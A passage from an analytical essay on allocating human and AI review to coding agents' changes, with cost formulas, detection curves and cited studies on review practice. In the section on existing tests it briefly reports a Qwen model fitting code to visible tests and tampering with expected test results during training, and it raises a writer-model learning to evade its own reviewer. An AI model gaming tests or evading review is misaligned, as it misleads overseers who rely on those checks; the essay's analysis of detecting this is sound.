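Wagner considered several shapes for the curve but said he lacked the data to choose between them. With an exponential curve, a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining defects each hour, and with a linear one, the same number each hour until none are left. An S-shaped curve starts slowly, which would suit a reviewer who has to understand an unfamiliar module before noticing its defects. The curve is flat for a tool that either recognises a pattern or doesn't, because extra time makes no difference.

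Another possibility is the power curve from the Lucent study, here written a·t^β, with β between 0 and 1. Here a is the number found in the first hour, so it rises in proportion to p. Setting the value of a little more reading equal to its cost now gives:

t* = (aβL / c)^(1/(1−β))

If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and doubling the number of defects quadruples the best review time instead of adding 52 minutes. This growth has a limit, because the predicted number of defects found would eventually exceed the number that exist, and the reviewer should stop once few are left. Lucent's standardised coefficient cannot be used as β.

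The next table applies six curves to the familiar and novel tasks. In every curve, the reviewer finds 55% of the defects in the first hour.

| How detection grows | Hours, familiar task | Hours, novel task | Loss left, novel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.59 | 1.96 | $125 |
| Power curve with β = 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.72 | $56 |
| Inverse-linear, 1 − 1/(1 + αt) | 0.46 | 1.40 | $222 |
| Half the defects easy, half hard | 0.45 | 1.07 | $263 |
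| Nothing for 30 minutes, then exponential | 1.23 | 1.91 | $63 |
| Linear until none remain | 1.82 | 1.82 | $0 |

Huang and colleagues use the third curve for convenience. In the fourth curve, λ is 2.5 for the half of the defects that are easy to find and 0.2 for the half that are hard. The reviewer quickly finds most of the easy defects and should then stop, although 92% of the remaining defects are hard.

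Across the six curves, the best review time varies by a factor of about two and a half for the novel task and by a factor of six for the familiar one. Most studies of review report only the share of defects that reviewers had found by the end, which gives a single point that all six curves pass through. To tell the curves apart, researchers would have to record when each reviewer found each defect, or assign reviewers at random to reviews of different lengths.

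Wagner chose the linear curve for the practical version of his model, assuming it was close enough to the others. But for a single change, a linear curve means that either every hour of review is worthwhile until the reviewer has found everything, or none is. His sensitivity analysis gives reason for caution, because the shape of the curve was among the stronger influences on the return for some techniques, including unit testing and design inspection.

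In *Optimal Resource Allocation for the Quality Control Process*, Jalote and Vishal assume that the effort needed to remove the next defect depends on the share already removed. The best share to remove is then the same however many defects there are, so twice as many defects need twice as much work. Doubling the defects in the novel task could therefore add 52 minutes to the review time, double it or (until the defects run out) quadruple it, depending on an assumption that nobody has checked for agents' code. Under most of these curves, a reviewer should spend longer on code with more defects.

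Experiments on AI reviewers provide some direct evidence, because a researcher can control how much work a model does. Lijo gave an AI reviewer a short brief containing nine financial figures and limited how many it could look up. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The exponential curve fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line, but it can't describe a search that ends, as this one did once the reviewer had checked all nine figures. Code review has no such end point, since a reviewer can always consider another input.

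*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines a situation closer to this one. Claude models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, at low, medium and high effort. Fifty-five of the changes were wrong even though they had passed the benchmark's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 33% of the wrong changes at low effort and 55% at high effort, and it did nearly as well at medium effort as at high. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behavior that exposed the fault, so some of the changes it missed may not have been wrong. Even so, the share caught appears to level off well short of 100% as effort increases.

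Human reviewers may also be limited in the share of defects they can find. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe won't learn it by spending another hour on the code. If a reviewer can never recognise 45% of the defects in the novel change, $270 of the expected loss remains however long the review lasts, and that amount grows with every additional defect. So the earlier result, that the remaining loss doesn't depend on p, fails for the changes the reviewer knows least about.

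### When nobody knows how many defects to expect

For a new kind of task, p is a guess. The formula still works fairly well, because the total cost rises linearly with p. The right value to use is therefore the average of the possible values rather than the most likely one. Suppose a team thinks there is an 80% chance that a task is as familiar as it looks, with 0.2 defects, and a 20% chance that it contains something the agent has badly misunderstood, with 2.2 defects. The average is 0.6, so the change warrants the full 1.96 hours of review even though it is probably routine.

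Guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. If a reviewer believes p is 0.2 when it is really 0.6, the short review adds $113 to the expected cost. The opposite mistake adds $54. In general, when the true value is m times the believed one, and both are high enough to justify some reading, the extra cost is:

(c/λ) × (m − 1 − ln m)

This is Lijo's result in the notation used here. Trusting an agent too much causes a greater loss than trusting it too little, and the gap grows with the size of the mistake. When trust is off by a factor of ten, the loss from too much trust is nearly five times the loss from too little.

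Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that was told the wrong error rate. 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer was told the correct rate, it checked everything and no errors got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Every reviewer that looked at a line exposing the error corrected it, so the whole difference came from checking less. The model was following instructions that included the costs, so this is a fair test of the arithmetic but weak evidence of how people behave.

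A company can estimate p and L more carefully by combining its records with the judgement of people who know the system. Freimut, Briand and Vollei, in *Determining Inspection Cost-Effectiveness by Combining Project Data and Expert Opinion*, did this at a Siemens mobile communications division. They used interviews to estimate what the project data lacked, such as the later cost of a defect. Their method assumes that the defects inspectors find would have cost as much, on average, as the ones they miss. If reviewers mostly notice mistakes that would have cost little, an L based on all defects will be too high and the formula will overstate how much reading is needed.

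Early reviews also help a team estimate p for later changes of the same kind, a benefit the formula leaves out. For example, a team might expect 50 similar changes and think p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6. Without more information, it should spend 1.19 hours reading each change. If it knew p, it would skip the reading at 0.05 and spend 1.96 hours at 0.6. This would save an average of $59 per change, or about $2,900 over all 50, which is equivalent to 29 reviewer-hours. Reviews give only partial knowledge of p, so learning from them is worth at most this much, but it justifies reading the first few changes much more closely than the formula suggests.

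Stopping review is harder to justify than starting it. In the example, reading a change isn't worth the money when p is below 0.125. Lijo points out that the number of clean audits in a row a team needs to be 95% confident that an error rate is below such a threshold is about three divided by the threshold. Here that means 23 audits, if each change has at most one defect and an audit finds every defect. With ordinary one-hour reviews, which find 55% of defects, the team would need 43 in a row that found nothing.

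### Very large losses

The formula becomes unreliable when a single defect could do enormous damage. If L is $10 million instead of $1,000, the best review time for the novel task is 13.5 hours, only seven times as long for a loss ten thousand times as large. This is because the formula assumes the reviewer keeps finding 55% of the remaining defects every hour until just one in 48,000 is left, which no study of code review comes close to supporting.

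The answer changes a lot if the reviewer cannot recognise even a small share of defects. If that share is 5%, $300,000 of expected loss remains after any amount of reading, and hours 10 to 13 do almost nothing to reduce it. The team would do better to reduce L, for instance by releasing the change to a few customers first or by making it easy to undo. Expected loss is also the wrong measure when a defect could close the company, because the owners couldn't make up the loss on later changes.

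A long review can be done by one person or split among several. With an exponential curve and equally good reviewers who work independently, one person reading for four hours finds as much as two people reading for two hours each. This isn't true of other curves. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl (2012), in *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, found from an experiment with students that the best number of people for a fixed budget depends on how the chance of finding each particular defect grows with time. If everyone needs an hour to get oriented, adding a second reader uses another hour of the budget. If different people can recognise different defects, a second reader may be the only way to find the ones the first can't recognise.

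### Novelty against stakes

The table below applies the exponential formula to the same 200-line change at three levels of loss. p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the task is new to the agent, and λ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the task is new to the reviewer.

| Task is new to | Low stakes (L = $100) | Moderate stakes (L = $1,000) | High stakes (L = $10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No reading | 0.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
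| The agent only | No reading | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| The reviewer only | No reading | No reading by this person | 6.9 hours, or 3.5 by someone who knows the code |
| Both | No reading | 0.9 hours, with $500 of expected loss left; prefer another check | 12.4 hours; change the reviewer, the check or the design |

The hours are illustrative, and the differences between rows are more reliable than the hours themselves. "No reading" means that reading for defects takes more time than it saves. The team may still want someone to understand the code or take responsibility for it, and automated checks should run in every case. The table also treats each change as if reviewers had unlimited time, but in practice, time spent on one change is unavailable for others.

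The third row covers a routine change in a module that the reviewer has never seen. In an hour, such a reviewer finds 18% of the defects, compared with 55% for someone who knows the module. This row is the easiest to get wrong because a routine change looks like it needs only a quick check.

Meta already uses risk to decide whether a person must read a change, but not how long they should spend on it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which ranks changes by their predicted chance of causing trouble, mainly a production incident. This ranking combines something like p with something like L. An agent's change can merge without a person reading it if it ranks among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved set of instructions with a strong safety record. For changes written by people, the default threshold is the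 safest 5%. An AI reviewer must also approve the change, and code subject to financial-reporting rules is excluded whatever its score.

To qualify, a set of instructions needs 60 days with no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. This is a practical way to estimate p before people stop reading the changes. RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. Meta reversed the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as others, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But low rates are expected because RADAR selects safe changes, and they don't measure how many more defects a human reader would have caught.

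RADAR's AI reviewer also treats high estimated review effort as a warning sign and sends the change to a person. According to the formula, this is the right decision only if that person knows the code well enough to find its defects reasonably quickly.

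## Dividing the checking among tests, AI reviewers and people

Finding defects by reading a change is slow when the code is unfamiliar. Tests, automated analysis, AI review and, for some programs, formal proof can each leave fewer defects for a person to find. Each check helps more if it works well on unfamiliar tasks and catches defects that the other checks miss.

### What each check can establish

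| Check | What a clean result establishes | How novelty weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Behavior that someone thought to test still works on the inputs they chose | New behavior has no tests yet |
| Tests the agent wrote | The code does what the agent took the request to mean | One misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests |
| Static analysis | The code contains none of the mistakes the tool can recognise | Few tools have rules for a private language or a new library |
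| AI review | The model found nothing worth reporting | The model may lack the same knowledge as the agent |
| Formal proof | The code meets its written specification for every input | Someone has to write a new specification, and proof tools may not support the language |
| A person reading the specification | The specification describes what that person wants | The person may not know which cases to ask about |
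| A person reading the code | That person found no defect they could recognise | Reading is slower and finds a smaller share |

Existing tests are most useful when a change should leave the program's behavior the same, and they work only if the agent doesn't edit them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that in 30% of its attempts during training, an internal Qwen model fitted its code to the particular tests it could see, and in nearly 4% it tampered with the tests' expected results. A finished agent may do these things more or less often, but an edit to an existing test deserves a person's attention even when the rest of the change doesn't.

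Tests that an agent writes for its own code are much weaker evidence. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks and asked five models to write tests for them. When the faulty code was already in the conversation, the tests caught about 14% of the faults. When the model started a new conversation with only the task description, the tests caught 25%. Giving the model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone.

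The tests ran more than 95% of the lines in both cases, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the models wrote worse expected answers after seeing the code. Most of the models were small, and the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose, which partly explains why even the better tests missed three-quarters of them. Still, having the tests written from the request alone, in a separate session, takes little extra effort.

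Static analysis, which scans code without running it, depends less on what a model has learned. A compiler checks a rare language as strictly as a common one, so it could reject about three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong Cangjie programs. But someone has to write rules for using a particular library correctly before static analysis can apply them.

A formal proof can replace much of the reading of the code, since it covers every possible input. In March 2026, *WybeCoder* reported that leading models could reliably prove simple functions correct, such as one that finds the largest item in a list, but rarely programs that rearrange arrays heavily. Newer models can probably prove more, but a proof still shows only that the code meets its specification.

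The proof also has to cover the whole specification. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build whole repositories of proved code, gives no credit for partial proofs. An agent might prove only the easy requirements, and its code may violate one it couldn't prove.

With a complete proof or a strong set of independent tests, a person can read the specification instead of the code. The specification is often shorter, and someone who knows the business but not the programming language may be able to judge it. But the Qwen Team points out that people often can't say everything they want until they see a wrong result. This is more likely when the task is new to them.

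### When checks miss the same defects

Suppose tests miss 40% of the defects in a change, an AI reviewer misses 40% and a person misses 45%. If they miss defects independently, the share that escapes is:

0.40 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 7.2%

If the AI reviewer misses exactly the defects that the tests miss, it adds nothing to the tests, and the share is:

0.40 × 0.45 = 18%

For a change with 0.6 expected defects that cost $1,000 each, the expected loss is $43 in the independent case and $108 in the other. The three miss rates alone don't determine which figure is right. They are consistent with any combined miss rate from zero, if at least one check catches each defect, to 40%, if the person also misses everything that gets past the tests.

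A team therefore needs to know what share of the *remaining* defects each check finds. The Django experiment by Shen, Zhang and Wang comes close to measuring this for an AI reviewer, because Claude Opus 5.5 caught 55% of the wrong changes that had already passed the tests.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* provides similar evidence for people and AI reviewers. The researchers traced 1,000 confirmed bugs in 98 public projects to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging and missed the other half, which were found later. Claude Opus 5's top five comments covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

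Together, the people and the model caught 82.1% of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 86%. The model evidently had more trouble with bugs that people miss, but it still found most of them. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for both.

Two reviews by the same model overlap more than reviews by two different models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. If the reviewers' misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 64%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.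 The study is small, and Song could not check some of the Claude records against the original output.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification will repeat the oversights of the model that wrote the code, but acknowledges that none of the papers it cites tested this arrangement directly. Giving the reviewer the requirements helps only if it applies them well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models comparing code with its requirements often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

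Many projects have the same AI product write and review code, which is the arrangement most likely to produce shared blind spots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents, of which 8.8% had a recognisable AI review. In about five-sixths of those, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Choosing a different product as reviewer may not help much, since two products can run on the same underlying model.

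### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer is one of the few that its developers have described in detail. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted lower recall to get higher precision, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. Written as a formula, their rule for when a comment is worth making is:

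value of a comment = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a correct comment saves $300, checking it takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour, and a false alarm costs another $50. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the reader doesn't know the code and needs an hour to check, the threshold rises to 43%. But that reader would also be less likely to notice the defect unaided. If a correct comment therefore saves $600, the threshold falls to 23%. So unfamiliar code can be a reason for an AI reviewer to report either more or less.

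Checking a review comment can realistically take an hour. In a talk on work done with colleagues, Trębacz recalled several comments on Trębacz's own code that had seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation.

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code. Training the model specifically for review improved it further. CriticGPT, the 2024 OpenAI model that McAleese and colleagues compared with human reviewers, influenced these methods but was too limited for everyday use.

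The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent had written entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Some comments were wrong, and some of the other 64% of changes surely contained defects, so the 36% is not a defect rate. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer was less accurate on agents' code, or that people cared less about fixing code they hadn't written.

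Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computing an AI reviewer needs. They gave a new reviewer varying amounts of time to find problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious problems using a small fraction of the computing that had gone into writing the code. Its recall was lower on Codex's code than on people's, and fell faster on Codex's code as the computing was reduced. This is a reason not to cut back on the computing used for AI review of agents' changes.

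The test set contained only known defects, so a reviewer got no credit for finding new ones. Because the examples came from an earlier AI reviewer, the set also excluded any defect that AI reviewers had consistently missed. The test can show whether a reviewer still finds what the earlier one found, but it can't measure how many defects both miss.

Those blind spots matter here because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. It could learn to write code that its own review doesn't flag. To check for this, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in changes written by agents and in changes written by people. By December 2025, it had seen no sign of weaker oversight. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. For instance, if agents' code contained more defects, the reviewer could miss a larger share of them and still comment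 just as often. Trębacz also said that some developers had begun to treat a clean AI review as proof that code was safe.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution can take less work than generating one. An agent may have to search widely for a correct solution, while a reviewer can reject a wrong one by finding a single input that breaks it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, checking solutions reliably is now harder than generating them.

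The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Finding one fault can be easy even when showing that there are none is hard, and the person approving a change usually wants to know that there are none. The Qwen Team's paper is also about choosing which answers to reward during training, when a model gets thousands of chances to exploit any weakness in the check. An ordinary pull request puts less of that pressure on the check.

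The trade-offs the paper describes also apply to ordinary review. Tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges are also cheap to run and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts cover the most and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them. In the Qwen Team's experiments, filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring how the model worked cut the share of tasks it passed by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A reviewer can similarly check the agent's log for signs that it edited the tests or copied an answer.

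### AI reviewers in benchmarks and public projects

Estimates of AI reviewers' recall vary widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 174 changes to public Python projects, each with one known defect, and the best system found about a third of the defects. Claude Opus 5's 64.2% is the closest comparison, because those bugs had also got past human reviewers. The models in *CR-Bench-v2* were older or smaller, and most of the systems did not explore the repository. In the tests with 1,000 public bugs, average recall rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5, released only about five months later.

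An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues judged 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers might like such a tool and reasonably keep using it, but a lack of comments from it would be little evidence that a change was safe.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public GitHub projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions made by people and 16.6% of those made by AI reviewers. The rates were similar for suggestions about defects, at 53.7% and 16.7%.

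The AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions as people, so these rates work out to roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions from each group. Developers did not adopt some 73,000 other suggestions from the AI reviewers. But most conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply, and some of the ignored suggestions were probably right.

AI reviewers and people also comment on different things. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, while many of the human comments asked what the code was for or why it had changed. In the benchmark of 1,000 public bugs, people were better at catching maintainability problems, and AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This suggests that people should do less of the line-by-line search and focus more on the code's purpose and structure.

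People often cite a lower merge rate as a reason not to leave review to AI. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that 45.2% of agents' pull requests merged when only bots had commented, compared with 68.4% when only people had. They blame noisy comments, which they identified partly by searching for keywords. But maintainers may not comment on changes they don't want, which would produce the same gap even if the bots' comments were excellent.

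### AI reviewers on unfamiliar tasks

No study found so far breaks down AI reviewers' performance by task novelty. The closest evidence comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, which includes 800 tasks from two private repositories that the models can't have trained on. Performance on those tasks was up to 25.5% lower than on the public ones.

Unfamiliar code is only one possible reason for the gap between the private and public repositories. In the private repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the public ones, and that difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The rest could come from unfamiliar code, the repositories' enormous size, or business knowledge that a human newcomer would also lack.

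Comparisons between programming languages don't settle the matter, because they mostly cover popular ones. The same study found no significant effect of language across the five it tested. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also covers only common languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5's recall varied little among them, from 59% in TypeScript to 66% in JavaScript.

*Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) examines a rarer case, business programs written in COBOL. Experts studied how two AI judges assessed 100 programs with deliberate errors and found that the judges repeatedly missed certain kinds of error, such as using a file before opening it. The researchers then added hints about these errors to the judges' instructions. A team could use its own experts' knowledge in the same way to improve an AI reviewer for a private language. The study had no matching set of programs in a common language, so it can't show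 whether the judges missed these errors because COBOL is rare.

Until somebody runs a direct comparison, it seems safest to assume that AI reviewers get worse on unfamiliar tasks, as coding agents do. On public code, a prompt that encouraged the reviewer to explore more improved its performance by up to 5.8% for 10% more money, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% at over five times the cost. The reviewer should be suspicious of the agent's description of the change, since reviewers missed some bugs because they trusted a misleading description or code comment.

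### Routing changes by risk

Few teams can apply every check to every change, so some use rules to decide which changes a person must read. Meta's RADAR system, which lets some low-risk changes merge unread, first checks where a change came from. If a fixed program makes the same edit everywhere, such as replacing one function name with another, people approve the program once and its individual changes need no AI review. Edits written by a model vary, so each one needs its own check.

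RADAR then uses a statistical model to rank changes by risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause production incidents. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the incidents would still come from unflagged changes.

RADAR's AI reviewer approves a change only if it can place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can reject them. Meta limits how many changes from each set of instructions can be merged in a day, and excludes sets with words such as "test" in their names so that agents don't alter tests without human review.

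None of these rules measures novelty directly. The track record requirement comes closest, because a new kind of task has no record and so goes to a person. It helps less when an AI uses well-tried instructions on an unusual part of the codebase. The risk score may reflect that, but a model that learns from past changes could be least reliable on a change unlike any of them.

Smaller companies can't train a risk model at Meta's scale. *DRS-OSS* (2025) is an open-source alternative that scores a change's risk using its description, its diff and measures such as size. It runs on a single graphics card, and teams can retrain it on their own repositories.

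### Three changes at one company

Suppose an online shop runs its warehouse vehicles with software written in a private programming language. In one week, an AI agent submits three changes: an update to a library the website uses, a feature that lets customers download invoices as PDFs, and a new protocol that vehicles use to reserve a stretch of aisle. The website uses a popular framework that the reviewers know well. To keep novelty separate from stakes, assume that a defect missed by the checks costs $5,000 whichever change it is in. The other figures in this example are also invented.

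| Change | Expected defects | Share the tests miss | Share of the rest the AI reviewer misses | Expected loss before a person reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library update | 0.1 | 30% | 50% | $75 |
| Invoice feature | 0.2 | 60% | 50% | $300 |
| Vehicle protocol | 0.6 | 80% | 80% | $1,920 |

The protocol starts with six times as many expected defects as the library update, but after the automated checks its expected loss is about 26 times as high. The checks are least effective on the protocol, where they are needed most. A company that allocated review time based only on the agent's error rates would give the protocol too little.

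For the **library update**, the diff may be a single line with a new version number, so reading it reveals almost nothing. The existing tests are the best check, because the website should behave as it did before. The formula for review time gives zero hours of reading for defects if the reader costs $100 an hour and finds 55% of defects in an hour. If the release notes list changes to functions the shop uses, the update is no longer routine and a person should review it.

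For the invoice feature, someone should first read the request and add what it leaves out, such as whether one customer can open another's invoice. A separate session can then write tests from the improved request without seeing the code. After the AI reviewer has searched the repository for conflicts, the human reviewer has about 1.1 hours under the formula, and should spend much of that time checking how the feature decides which invoices to show.

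For the **vehicle protocol**, an engineer who knows the vehicles should write down the rules and some example exchanges before the agent writes any code. The examples should include what happens when a message arrives twice or two vehicles ask for the same aisle at once. They then become tests that aren't based on the agent's misunderstandings. The AI reviewer needs the private language's documentation and a list of common mistakes in using it.

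A team could also describe the protocol in a language that a proof tool supports and prove that two vehicles can never hold the same stretch of aisle. The proof would cover only the description, so somebody would still have to check that the code in the private language matches it. By the formula, an expert should spend about 3.4 hours reading the code. A reader who finds only 18% of the defects in an hour would need 6.7 hours and would still leave four times as much expected loss, so the company should save its expert's time for this change.

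## Where human review becomes the bottleneck

The online shop's three changes need about 4.5 hours of human reading, which a small team can fit into a week. Thirty such changes would need 45 hours, and agents can easily produce that many. A team with no extra reviewers must then read faster or leave some changes unread. The most detailed record of this comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output.

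### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company put no limit on developers' use of its AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

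The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused much of this increase but not all of it. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used AI more, reaching 46% above its earlier level in the study's main estimate. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

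The company also had more active developers by the end, so total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% |
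| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Since volume tripled, these shares imply that the total number of substantive reviews rose by roughly two-thirds. But the number of changes that merged or closed with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

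The changes that did get substantive review took longer. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all merged changes peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because the company kept up by putting fewer changes through substantive review.

### Why steady reverts do not show that quality held

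A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. If lighter review had let many more serious defects through, reverts should have become more common. Their share of pull requests actually fell slightly, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They give several reasons not to conclude more than that:

- The company decides which pull requests to label as AI-written, and the label may go to safer changes.
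- Rapid growth dilutes the share. If 1,000 changes in one month lead to 20 reverts the next, when developers submit 1,250, the share looks like 1.6% instead of 2%.
- Developers revert only the problems they notice. Reverts miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones, because they didn't have access to the company's bug reports. They did check whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier.

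*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Because the projects mostly used agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks, this gives some further reassurance about familiar work but little evidence about novel work.

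### Newer and older repositories

At the company, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The company's core product is a Ruby program first written in 2012, so this fits the idea that agents do best on code similar to what they were trained on.

These percentages measure how many more pull requests developers submitted, not how many contained errors. An agent could help less in old code because it makes more mistakes there, because developers trust it less, or because deciding what to change takes longer than changing it. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of its languages and tools. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the 12% that an agent's change is more likely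 to contain a defect in old code than in new code.

### Review in public repositories

Records from public projects show less human review than the company's do. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. Only AI had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

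People may have read some of the other 84%, since Duma and colleagues counted approvals without comment as no review. The figure also depends heavily on which projects accept agents' work. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same for agents' changes (30.1%) as for people's (30.8%).

On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. A comment on an agent's pull request is therefore weaker evidence that someone examined the code, which makes measures of substantive review based on this kind of record less reliable.

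The trend in public projects may be the opposite of the company's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for people's changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Both trends could be real, because the company had a public target for output and most open-source projects don't.

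### How many hours careful reading would take

A careful review covers 200 lines an hour. At that speed, based on the company's figures, the average developer's 21.2 pull requests of 35 lines each would have taken 3.7 hours a month to read in early 2025. By April 2026, 44.3 pull requests of 61 lines each would have taken 13.5 hours a month.

These totals are probably too low because they come from multiplying the average number of pull requests by the *median* size, and a few very large changes can contain most of the lines. He et al. also give the average number of lines each developer changed per month, after capping the size of the largest 1% of pull requests.

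| Basis for the estimate | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size × number of pull requests | 742 lines, 3.7 hours | 2,702 lines, 13.5 hours |
| Average lines changed per developer | 5,246 lines, 26 hours | 12,505 lines, 63 hours |

Sixty-three hours is about two-fifths of a working month, so every developer would have to spend two days a week reading a colleague's output. That overestimates the review needed, because some of those lines are simple deletions or are in generated files. The sensible amount is probably between 13.5 and 63 hours.

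Reviewing code may also cost more than generating it with AI. The company spent $856 per developer in April 2026 on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. If a reviewer's hour costs $100, reading one developer's changes carefully would cost $1,350 by the lower estimate and about $6,250 by the higher one.

Meta has a similar problem. Adams and colleagues report that over a year, the average change by a human developer roughly doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines of code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

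### Sharing too few hours

The formula for the best review time assumes that the reviewer has unlimited hours. Suppose a reviewer receives ten familiar changes and five novel ones in a week, with the same figures as before: 0.2 expected defects in each familiar change and 0.6 in each novel one, a loss of $1,000 per escaped defect, and a λ of 0.8. Ideally, the reviewer would spend 0.59 hours on each familiar change and 1.96 on each novel one, or 15.7 hours altogether, but only 8 hours are available.

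The reviewer should share out the 8 hours so that the last minute spent on any change prevents the same expected loss. If it prevented more on one change than on another, moving a minute between them would be an improvement. After t hours on a change, more reading saves

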